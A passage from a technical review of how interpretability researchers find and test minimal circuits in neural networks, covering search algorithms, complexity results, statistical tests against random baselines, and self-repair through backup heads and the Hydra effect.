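| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | Fails without any one, but passes without v₂ and v₃ together | Locally minimal |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Fails without any one, but passes without v₂ and v₃ together | Locally minimal |
| v₂, v₄ | Fails without either or both, but v₁ alone is smaller | Subset-minimal |
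| v₁ | Fails when empty | Cardinally minimal |

The paper wrongly presents the five-component circuit as only quasi-minimal, with v₁ as its single essential component. Removing v₂ alone leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong whenever x₁ is 1, and removing v₃, v₄ or v₅ alone also breaks the circuit. The whole model would have been a correct example, because v₆ can be removed without breaking it.

Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 pass, and all 16 are quasi-minimal. The eight without v₆ are locally minimal. Five are subset-minimal: v₁ alone and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Of these, only v₁ is cardinally minimal.

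A locally minimal circuit can therefore be five times larger than necessary, and this ratio has no upper limit. The same paper describes a network in which one unit does the task and the other units form any number of pairs that cancel out. Removing any single unit breaks the output, so the whole network is locally minimal however many pairs it has. The same is true of the cancelling +1 and −1 nodes in Niels and Iván's *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*.

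### Three searches and their cost

The cheapest search is a binary search, which Adolfi and colleagues use to find a quasi-minimal circuit:

1. List the components in some order. The model passes with none of them removed and fails with all of them removed.
2. Remove the first half of the list and test what remains.
3. If it passes, try removing more of the list. If it fails, try removing less. Each time, choose the point halfway between the longest removal known to pass and the shortest known to fail.
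4. Stop when removing the first j components passes and removing the first j + 1 fails.

The result is the circuit without the first j components. Removing component j + 1 as well is known to break it, but the components after that may be unnecessary.

A greedy pass instead goes through the list once, removing each component if the circuit still passes the test without it. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing leaves a circuit that fails the test if any single remaining component is removed. Van Breda and Acar used this procedure to prune without an evolutionary search.

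| Search | Guarantee | Evaluations for n components | GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs | GPT-2 small's 32,500 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | About log₂ n | 8 | 15 |
| One greedy pass | Subset-minimal if the pass condition is monotonic | n | 156 | 32,500 |
| Repeated greedy passes | Locally minimal | At most n(n + 1)/2 | 12,246 | 528 million |

These guarantees describe the worst result a search can return, and a search with a weaker guarantee sometimes finds a smaller circuit. In the XOR model, greedy passes return the five-component circuit in any order, because v₆ is the only component they can remove. A binary search that starts from v₁ returns all six components. If it starts from v₆, its first step removes v₆, v₅ and v₄ together, and it ends with v₁, v₂ and v₃ after two evaluations. Removing components in batches lets it drop a cancelling pair that no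 sequence of single removals can.

### Monotonic pass conditions

A pass condition is *monotonic* if a passing circuit always still passes after more components are added to it. Under such a condition, a single greedy pass is enough to reach subset-minimality. The proof is short:

1. Let C be the circuit that the greedy pass returns, and suppose that a smaller circuit C′ inside C also passes.
2. Choose a component v that is in C but not in C′.
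3. Let D be the circuit at the moment when the search tested v. The search only ever removes components, so D contains all of C.
4. The search kept v, so D without v failed.
5. But D without v contains C′, which passes. By monotonicity, D without v should also have passed, which is a contradiction.

Monotonicity also makes local minimality and subset-minimality equivalent. If a circuit still passes after losing a group of components, it passes after losing only one of them, since that leaves a larger circuit. Under monotonicity, a second greedy pass also removes nothing.

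Ordinary score-matching is not monotonic when some components lower the score, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do. Suppose a model has a name mover that adds 3 to the logit difference, a helper that adds 0.6, and a negative head that subtracts 0.4. The full model scores 3.2, and a circuit passes if it scores within 0.5 of that.

| Circuit | Score | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover, helper, negative head | 3.2 | 0 | Pass |
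| Name mover, helper | 3.6 | 0.4 | Pass |
| Name mover, negative head | 2.6 | 0.6 | Fail |
| Name mover | 3.0 | 0.2 | Pass |

The name mover passes alone but fails once the negative head is added. Requiring only a minimum score of 2.7, with no upper limit, would still fail the pair, because its score of 2.6 is too low. The condition would be monotonic if every component added a fixed positive amount, because the gap would then equal the total contribution of the omitted components, which can only shrink as the circuit grows.

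This model also shows why one greedy pass may not be enough. If the search tests the helper first, it keeps the helper, because removing it would lower the score to 2.6. The search then removes the negative head and keeps the name mover. The helper is now unnecessary, but the search won't test it again until a second pass.

The published IOI results show the same problem in a real model. The naive circuit lies inside the 26-head circuit but has a smaller faithfulness gap, about 0.1 compared with 0.46, and the whole model's gap is zero. With a tolerance of 0.2, the naive circuit and the whole model pass but the 26-head circuit fails, so the proof above doesn't apply to a greedy search on this task. The two circuits differ in more than their negative heads, so these heads may not be the only cause of the 26-head circuit's larger gap.

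### Blocking sets

A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. Suppose a component s supplies the input to two redundant paths, one made of components a and b and the other of c, d and e. The task requires s and at least one intact path. A greedy pass that removes a first returns {s, c, d, e}, while one that removes c first returns {s, a, b}. Both circuits are subset-minimal, but the second has one fewer component.

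Hadad and colleagues find the smallest circuit by first looking for *blocking sets*, which are sets of components whose removal from the model makes it fail. In this example, {s} is a blocking set, and so is any pair that breaks both paths:

{a, c}, {a, d}, {a, e}, {b, c}, {b, d}, {b, e}

A set that contains at least one member of every blocking set is called a *hitting set*. If the pass condition is monotonic, the hitting sets are exactly the passing circuits:

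- Every passing circuit is a hitting set. If a circuit shared nothing with some blocking set, it would lie entirely within the model minus that set. The model fails without the set, so by monotonicity any circuit inside what remains fails too.
- Every hitting set passes. If a hitting set H failed, then everything outside H would be a blocking set, because removing it leaves only H. But H would share nothing with that blocking set, so it wouldn't be a hitting set after all.

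The smallest passing circuit is therefore the smallest hitting set, which here is {s, a, b}. Conversely, the smallest set that shares a component with every passing circuit is the smallest blocking set.

The search starts with the smallest blocking sets to avoid listing them all. Testing the six components one at a time finds one blocking set, {s}. The smallest hitting set is then also {s}, which fails as a circuit. The search next tests the ten pairs that don't include s, since any set containing s blocks, and finds that six of them block. The smallest hitting set is now {s, a, b}, which passes, so the search ends after 18 evaluations, compared with 64 for testing every circuit.

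A search that stops early still gives a lower bound on the size of a passing circuit. Every passing circuit must hit all the blocking sets, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that hits the ones found so far. In the example, this bound is one component after the first round and three after the second. Because a three-component circuit passes, three is the smallest size a passing circuit can have.

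Without monotonicity, the bound can be wrong. In the XOR model, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ makes the whole model fail, so the first round of the search would rule out every circuit that lacks any of the five. The five-component circuit passes, so the search would return it as the smallest, even though v₁ alone also passes.

### Certified circuits in vision networks

Finding blocking sets is therefore useful only if the pass condition is monotonic. Hadad and colleagues propose a monotonic condition that must hold over a whole region of inputs. The circuit runs on an input z near a chosen image, while the components outside it produce the outputs they would have on another nearby input z′. For every choice of z and z′, the circuit's output must stay within a tolerance of the model's output on z. The region of allowed z′ must include the region of allowed z.

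Adding a component v to the circuit fixes v's output at its value for z, where previously it could take its value for any z′. The worst error is then taken over fewer cases, so it can't increase. This argument assumes that v's output for one input can be combined with the other components' outputs for another. The theorem guarantees this by requiring every such combination to arise from some single input in the region.

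That requirement is hard to meet in a network with several layers. The first layer's outputs determine the second layer's, so a second-layer neuron's output on one image usually can't occur alongside the first layer's outputs on a different image. If every neuron is a component, the requirement holds exactly only when the later neurons' outputs are constant over the region. A tester could avoid this problem by letting each outside component vary independently over a range covering every output it could produce when the components before it vary in the same way. This test would be stricter and would probably give larger circuits.

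To check a condition over a continuous region, the team used α,β-CROWN, a program that tries to prove statements about every input in a given region. They joined the model and the circuit into one network and used the program to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than the tolerance. They tested four networks. Three recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth estimates control values for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters, which scan the image, in the other three.

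The first experiment ran one greedy pass for each batch of three images. The sampled version checked only those three images, while the certified version also required a proof covering small changes to every pixel. Both versions knocked out components by setting them to zero.

| Network | Components | Sampled circuit size | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Certified circuit size | Time per sampled circuit | Time per certified circuit |
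|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the certified circuits hold over the region by construction. They were only 2% to 26% larger than the sampled circuits, but took between three and 50 minutes each. (The paper's description of the MNIST network counts 31 neurons, but the layers it lists, of 13, 11 and 10, add up to 34.)

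The size of a certified circuit depends heavily on how large a region it has to cover. When the allowed change to each MNIST pixel rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network. The share of sampled circuits that held over the region fell from 46% to zero. A neuron that is unnecessary on the tested images can therefore be necessary on images that look almost the same.

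A second experiment kept the images fixed and varied the outputs of the components outside the circuit. For MNIST, certified circuits averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for circuits found by replacing those outputs with zeros and 19.2 for circuits found by replacing them with averages. Only 58% of the circuits found with zeros and 56% of those found with averages passed the certified test. The certified circuits were probably smaller, despite the stricter proof, because the certified test replaces outputs with those from nearly identical images, which disturbs the network much less than zeros or averages do.

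This is a weakness if the goal is to find out which components the task needs. A neuron's output on a nearly identical picture of a seven still carries information about the seven, which a knockout should remove. The test shows that small changes to the outside components don't matter, but not that the network could do without them. In one case in the next experiment, even the empty circuit passed, and the team excluded it from the results.

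### How close greedy circuits came to the bound

The third experiment required circuits to withstand simultaneous changes to the image and to the components outside the circuit. It used 50 MNIST images, one per circuit. The team looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which gives at most 6,579 candidates in a 34-neuron network. They ran the tests in parallel on 14 workers with a limit of 30 seconds each. Testing every possible circuit would have taken about 17 billion evaluations, compared with 34 for a greedy pass.

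Some greedy circuits were as small as the lower bound. In some runs, the hitting set passed the test, which made it a smallest circuit if the condition was monotonic. Binary search was the fastest of the three methods but returned larger circuits than the greedy pass. The search for blocking sets was the slowest.

No circuit was smaller than its bound, as expected if the condition was monotonic, but this doesn't prove that it was. The experiment took the outputs of all outside components from one nearby image at a time, so it did not allow the free mixing that the monotonicity argument requires. Where a greedy circuit was larger than its bound, either the circuit was too big or the bound was too low, because larger blocking sets could still have raised the bound.

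### Which problems are intractable

A greedy pass takes few evaluations, while the search for blocking sets can take exponentially many. Adolfi and colleagues show that this difficulty is probably unavoidable for any method that must find small circuits in every possible network. They studied multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of successive layers of neurons, and knocked out components by setting them to zero. A circuit passes if it gives exactly the same output as the model, either on one given input or on every possible input.

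| Problem | One given input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a passing circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |
| Count the passing circuits of at most u neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
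| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most u neurons that include a member of every passing circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Researchers usually treat a problem as tractable if such an algorithm solves it. No polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every possible input. The #P results are the counterpart for counting problems.

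The proof for the first problem turns a question about graphs into a question about circuits. Suppose the question is whether a graph contains a triangle, meaning three points that are all connected to each other. The corresponding network has one neuron for each point, one for each line, an input neuron and an output neuron. A line's neuron is active only if the neurons for both its endpoints are present, and the output neuron is active only if at least three line neurons are active. A passing circuit of eight neurons exists only if the graph has a triangle, whose three points and three lines make up the circuit along with the input and output. Triangles are easy to find, but the same construction works for any number k of points that are all connected to each other, and finding a large group of this kind is NP-hard.

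All the connections in this network are positive, so the pass condition is monotonic: adding neurons never stops a circuit from passing. A greedy search can therefore quickly find a subset-minimal circuit, meaning one with no smaller passing circuit inside it. But that circuit may consist of three separate lines with six endpoints, 11 neurons in total, even if the graph also contains a triangle, which would need fewer neurons. Finding the smallest circuit remains NP-hard even when the pass condition is monotonic.

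Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in shallow networks, since the network in the proof has only four layers. It is also hard when the search is limited to small circuits. One could test every circuit of up to u neurons, but the number of tests grows roughly as n to the power u. Adolfi and colleagues show that there is probably no algorithm in which the exponential part of the running time depends only on u. Under standard assumptions, they also rule out polynomial-time algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons, or a fixed percentage, of the smallest circuit. The problem remains hard for algorithms that are allowed to fail occasionally.

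Some useful problems are still tractable, including finding a quasi-minimal circuit and finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. One can also check whether the output on a given input stays the same no matter which k neurons are removed from a chosen set H. This is hard in general but feasible when H is small, because the running time is exponential only in the size of H. A researcher who suspects that ten neurons can substitute for one another has at most 1,024 combinations to test, however large the network is.

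### What hardness means in practice

These worst-case results show that no fast method works for every network. The proofs rely on networks built to encode hard problems, and trained networks might be much easier to search. The results also concern how the computation required grows with network size, so a search can still solve small cases completely. For example, TaxiNet's eight filters allow only 256 circuits.

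Large NP-complete problems can often be solved in practice. When a circuit has to match the model on only one given input, the problems can be translated into satisfiability problems, which involve deciding whether any setting of true-or-false variables meets a list of conditions. Good solvers exist for these. Finding the smallest hitting set is also hard in the worst case, but the MNIST experiment used a standard solver for it. There is probably no equally efficient translation when a circuit must match the model on every input.

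However, counting evaluations can understate the computation a search needs. Fifteen evaluations would be enough for a binary search over GPT-2 small's edges, but if each one required a proof over a continuous region, even one could be infeasible. Hadad and colleagues point out that such proofs are NP-hard for networks of this general kind, and proving properties of transformers remains a major challenge.

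Adolfi and colleagues think their results help explain why existing searches return unfaithful or oversized circuits. ACDC removes one edge at a time and runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Adolfi and colleagues also doubt that trained networks are much easier than the worst case, given the evidence so far. But a poor result from one search method doesn't show that a better method would fail. The evolutionary search described earlier usually found smaller circuits than greedy pruning did, so some oversized circuits are due to the search method.

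A paper that reports a smallest circuit therefore needs more evidence than the fact that its search stopped. If the pass condition is monotonic, a lower bound equal to the circuit's size would be enough. If the circuit is larger than the bound, the paper could still report both numbers. For example, a 12-component circuit with a lower bound of nine is at most three components larger than necessary.

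## Judging a circuit against random circuits

The IOI circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, and removing one of its least important heads changes the score by 0.04. It is hard to tell from these numbers alone whether the gap is small or the head is needed. A gap of 0.46 would be impressive if other circuits of the same size missed by 3 logits, but not if they missed by 0.5. Taking the same measurements on randomly chosen circuits and edges is one way to find out.

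*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces five statistical tests, three of which use random baselines, and applies them to six published circuits. It treats each circuit as a set of edges. It measures faithfulness as the mean squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's across prompts, so errors on different prompts can't cancel. None of the tests requires a search over sets K.

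### The five tests

Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim about the circuit, and rejects it if the data would be very unlikely if that claim were true. Shi and colleagues used a significance level of 0.05, which means a test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | The circuit passes if the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | How far the observed share is from 50% | Keeps the null |
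| Independence | The model's scores are unrelated to its scores without the circuit | A measure of dependence between the two sets of scores | Keeps the null |
| Minimality | Removing this edge has a larger effect than removing over 90% of irrelevant edges | Share of random edges with a smaller effect | Keeps the null for every edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits that are less faithful | Rejects the null |
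| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits whose removal does less damage | Rejects the null |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the differences. In the earlier two-prompt example, the model scored 5 and 1 and the circuit scored 4 and 2. The circuit wins on one of the two prompts, which is an ideal result for this test, although its score is off by 1 on both. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail. A perfect circuit would also fail under the formula as printed, because it would tie with the model on every prompt and ties don't count as wins. Anyone who reuses the test should leave out ties or count each as half a win.

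The independence test builds on the removal test. If the circuit alone performs the task, the damaged model's score on a prompt should not help predict the intact model's score. Shi and colleagues measure the relationship between the two scores with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which can also detect nonlinear relationships. They then shuffle one model's scores among the prompts many times to see how often chance produces a relationship as strong.

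This test can detect leftover information that an average would hide, such as when a damaged model scores zero on average but still does better on the prompts where the intact model scores well. But a damaged model that scored exactly 3 on every prompt would pass, even though it could still do the task, because a constant is independent of any other variable. The plain removal test would catch this case, so it makes sense to run both.

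The sufficiency and partial necessity tests compare the candidate with whole random circuits. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by starting with no edges and adding random paths from the input to the output until the circuit reaches the required size. They draw 100 random circuits for each comparison. At a target of 90% and a significance level of 0.05, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

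A tester can make the sufficiency test harder by using larger random circuits, but only up to a limit, because a random circuit that contains the whole candidate should be about as faithful as the candidate. If 20% of the random circuits contain it, requiring the candidate to beat more than 80% of them would be unreasonable.

### Testing each edge for minimality

To judge whether an edge is necessary, one would like to know what removing an unnecessary edge does. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which edges are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues get around this by adding edges that they assume are irrelevant:

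1. Add a random path from input to output to the circuit, making sure that it brings in at least one new edge.
2. Choose one of the new edges at random and remove it. Record the absolute change in score on each prompt and average these changes.
3. Go back to the original circuit and repeat, to build up a distribution of effects. Shi and colleagues did this 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 small circuits and 1,000 times for the others.
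4. Remove one edge from the original circuit and measure its effect in the same way.
5. Find the share of random edges with a smaller effect. If it is significantly below 90%, count the edge as unnecessary.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every edge in the circuit. The circuit fails if any edge is unnecessary.

The more edges a circuit has, the more likely the test is to wrongly count at least one as unnecessary. Shi and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of edges tested. For 100 edges, each test uses a level of 0.0005 instead of 0.05. With 1,000 random edges for comparison, an edge counts as unnecessary only if it ranks above fewer than about 870 of them, compared with about 885 without the correction.

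The correction therefore makes it easier for a circuit to pass. This suits a researcher who wants to be sure before calling an edge unnecessary, but not one who wants to claim that every edge is needed. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, suggests developing multiple-testing methods for circuits and notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete or minimal.

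The test removes edges from an otherwise intact circuit, so it corresponds to the 2022 minimality score with K empty. Like that score, it can miss an edge's contribution when a redundant path compensates for the edge's removal. A circuit can therefore fail this test and still pass the 2022 test.

Some of the added paths may also be relevant, because the IOI circuit is incomplete and a random path may restore something the model uses. This does little harm if fewer than a tenth of the random edges matter, because a circuit edge has to beat only 90% of them. If more than a tenth matter, a necessary edge can fail just because the comparison set contains other useful edges.

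### Results for six circuits

Two of the circuits come from Tracr models, so the correct answers are known. One is the model that computes the proportion of "x" characters, and the other reverses a sequence. Researchers had found the other four circuits in trained models. They are the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit and two more:

- The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, repeats text it has seen before. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it should give "ley".
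- The greater-than circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts on which circuit outscores model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, both | Pass (always ties) | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.67) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass, but see below |
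| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |

The p-value is the smallest significance level at which the test would reject the null, so a low one counts against the circuit here. (The caption to the paper's own table describes a tick as a rejected null, but according to the text, a tick in this table means a pass.)

The paper contradicts itself about the docstring circuit. The main text describes it as minimal, while an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones and that only the induction and compiled circuits pass the test. The main text adds that the random edges had almost no effect in this small model, and that one can still remove a few of the circuit's edges without affecting faithfulness. If the random edges all do nothing, a circuit edge can rank above 90% of them by a tiny margin.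 The test should therefore also require a minimum effect size, since ranks don't measure how large an effect is.

Shi and colleagues also removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effect. The greater-than circuit stayed faithful after losing about 50% of its edges, and the IOI circuit after losing about 20%, so these circuits didn't fail because of just one or two borderline edges. However, some of the removable IOI edges may belong to backup heads, whose importance would be underestimated by a measurement on the intact circuit. The IOI circuit's faithfulness also rose and fell as they removed edges. They connect this with heads that lower the score, such as the negative name movers.

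All four discovered circuits did much better against random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. Shi and colleagues conclude that these circuits are far from random, even though they fall short of the ideal.

Beating a random circuit with 90% of the model's edges doesn't show that a candidate circuit is close to the best one, because removing a tenth of the edges at random usually ruins the model's performance on the task. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with a 90% chance, it has all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

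The partial necessity results depend on where the random circuits come from. When Shi and colleagues drew same-sized random circuits from the edges outside the candidate, removing the candidate did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit for all four tasks. When they drew from the whole model, the docstring circuit failed the test. Random circuits from the whole model can include some of the candidate's edges, and removing a few of those may be enough to ruin the model's performance on the task.

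### When removing everything does less damage

Shi and colleagues compared removing a candidate circuit with removing increasingly large random circuits, up to the whole model. When they replaced the removed parts with resampled values, removing the whole model did less damage on the IOI and greater-than tasks than removing the candidate circuit alone, although one would expect larger removals to do more damage. When they used zeros instead, the candidate's advantage over random circuits shrank steadily as the random circuits grew.

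They suggest that the measure reflects artefacts of the data. They also consider that every edge in the circuit may be essential, so removing a few would do as much damage as removing them all. The second explanation could account for why the two removals do equal damage, but not why removing the whole model does less.

How resampling works offers a fuller explanation. When every component takes its value from a substitute sentence, the result is an ordinary run of the model on that sentence. The IOI substitutes contain three different names, with nothing in particular to favour Mary or John, so the model should score near zero. Removing only the circuit leaves an unusual mixture of components, some responding to the original sentence and others to the substitute, which can favour the wrong name.

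Suppose the intact model scores 3.5, the fully knocked-out model scores 0, and the model without the circuit scores −1. The squared gap from the intact model is 12.25 for the fully knocked-out model and 20.25 for the model without the circuit. The damage measure is therefore higher when only the circuit is removed, although a score of −1 may mean that the remaining components still carry information about the names.

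*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, handles a similar problem by keeping the sign of its faithfulness ratios. A ratio below zero means that a knockout pushed the score below that of a fully corrupted run, and rounding it up to zero would hide this. The clearest way to report a removal test is to give the damaged model's score next to F(∅), the score with everything knocked out, and to repeat the test with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

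### Making the random comparison fair

Comparisons with random removals have become common since 2024. They are most useful when the random removal leaves the model largely intact. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in a small circuit, and reports accuracy after cutting either the circuit or random edges:

| Task | Intact model | Circuit cut | Random cut |
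|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Docstring | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

For agreement, the random cut causes a drop of 12 percentage points. Cutting the circuit causes a drop of 52 points, so only about 40 of those points exceed the effect of a random cut.

Random removals also destroy performance on the task once they are large enough. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this for directions in a layer's activity rather than for edges. Deleting the directions that carried the answer caused relative losses of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten cases, while deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 0.039. But on a bracket-matching task, the procedure deleted 100 directions from a layer only 128 wide, and deleting 100 random ones was destructive too, so a comparison at that size can't show whether the task depended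 on the chosen directions in particular.

Giving the random circuits the same overall mix of sizes as the discovered ones isn't enough if the comparison pools all the sizes. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of defensible settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers matter most and how widely the circuit is spread. With all sizes pooled, pairs of discovered circuits led to different statements 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits of matching sizes, so the discovered circuits looked less consistent than chance.

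When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the figures were 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. The pooled result was misleading because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP layers, so the rule always gives the same statement for random sets that large.

The corrected average also hides a change with circuit size. At 200 edges, discovered circuits disagreed less often than random ones (51% against 64%), but at 500 edges they disagreed more often (43% against 14%). The study measured consistency rather than faithfulness, but a test of either should compare circuits of the same size and check that random circuits of that size can still give varied results.

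The knockout value can also make the comparison useless. Gao and Gao ran their in-context learning circuit alone by replacing the outputs of about a thousand other heads at the last position of the prompt. When the replacements were too far from the heads' normal outputs, the later layers received activity unlike any they had received before, and the test could no longer rank sets of heads. The test could rank them when the replacements were averages over a matched set of prompts. With these averages, the final set of 189 heads scored 0.93 and 1.62 on two kinds of label, while a random set scored −0.64 and −0.98. However, the circuit also scored better than the intact model, so beating random heads did not show that it matched the model.

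A circuit found by search can easily beat random circuits, even in a fair comparison. The search picks the best circuit it can find, so the circuit's lead may come partly from quirks of the prompts used in the search. Scoring every circuit on new prompts removes that advantage. In Mahale's study, the average overlap between two circuits was about 45 times what chance would give for circuits of 200 edges, but it was still only 14%.

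Random baselines are also of little help in choosing between good candidates. *MechRL* (2026) checks that a random subgraph of equal size is unfaithful, which shows that the choice of edges matters but doesn't rule out an equally good or better choice. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size found by the same method on tasks with a known reference circuit, and finds that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes behaves worse on held-out data.

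Removal can be even less discriminating, because removing a mediocre circuit can break the model as thoroughly as removing a good one. *Query Circuits* (2025) used several methods to find circuits for multiple-choice questions. The circuits differed in faithfulness, but what remained of the model after removing them was uniformly unfaithful.

### Keeping a null hypothesis is weak evidence

A circuit passes the equivalence, independence and minimality tests unless the data provide enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis, so a small or noisy sample makes passing easier. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, far outside the allowed 40% to 60%. At the same rate, six wins in 25 prompts would give a p-value of about 0.07 and the circuit would pass, while 24 wins in 100 would give a p-value below 0.001 and it would fail.

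Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. This affects the induction circuit most, because its independence result is one of the main reasons they rank it closest to the ideal. The induction dataset had 40 passages of 300 tokens each, and the independence test's p-value of 0.67 doesn't show how strong a dependence the test could have detected.

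Testers can report the smallest effect they would probably have found. In their study of copying circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a frequency band's accuracy advantage on its own words if that advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They also ran their method on six small transformers known to use different components for two rules, and it detected the difference. A null result is much more informative when the method has passed such a check.

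To test equivalence, one can also reverse the null hypothesis and assume that the circuit and the model differ by more than a stated tolerance. The circuit then passes only if the data rule this out, which is harder with a small sample.

### Comparing with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for a different baseline. Its name comes from a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper describes the work of Shi and colleagues as the closest existing version of the testing it wants, but proposes to randomise the network instead of the circuit. The tester applies the same method to B networks with random weights and calculates

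p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks scores as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Comparing against random circuits tests whether the chosen edges are special within the trained model. Using random networks instead tests whether the method would have found an equally convincing explanation where training had produced no mechanism. The search runs again on every random network, so it raises the baseline scores as much as the real circuit's score.

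The paper tried this on probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of the language model BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random copies of BERT.

Applying the idea to circuits is harder, because a random network usually can't do the task. On IOI its logit difference would be close to zero, so a circuit that does nothing could match it if the gap is measured in logits, and measuring the match as a percentage would mean dividing by almost zero. Partially trained networks, which the paper also suggests, may be a better comparison if they have already learned some of the task.

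## Backup components and why several different circuits can pass

Most classes in the IOI circuit contain several heads that do much the same job, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed some copies of the name movers. They knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search with those heads still knocked out and found that heads that had previously barely affected the output were now its main contributors.

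They applied their 2% cut-off, left out the S-inhibition heads that had also gained influence, and called the remaining eight heads backup name movers. In the intact model, the eight behave in quite different ways:

| Heads | Behaviour before the knockout |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it, much as name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to both names and copy both |
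| 11.2 | Attends more to the repeated name and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second mention of the repeated name |

The paper contradicts itself about what head 9.7 does next. The main text says the head copies the repeated name, but an appendix says it writes negatively, which would lower that name's logit. Only the first four heads look like spare name movers.

Wang and colleagues add that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. This makes the arbitrary 2% cut-off less worrying, but it also means that the circuit's behaviour can't show that these eight heads are the right ones.

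They guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

### Self-repair in other models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its output added directly to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit fell when they replaced the output with resampled values.

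For most layers, the second number was smaller than the first, although one would expect it to be at least as large because a knockout also disrupts later layers that use the missing output. Later layers had changed their outputs in ways that made up for much of the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

The network compensated in two ways. In one example, knocking out attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less after a knockout. In the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their balance changed with depth, and when the team knocked out layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLPs. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout could still have contributed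 to it in GPT-2 small.

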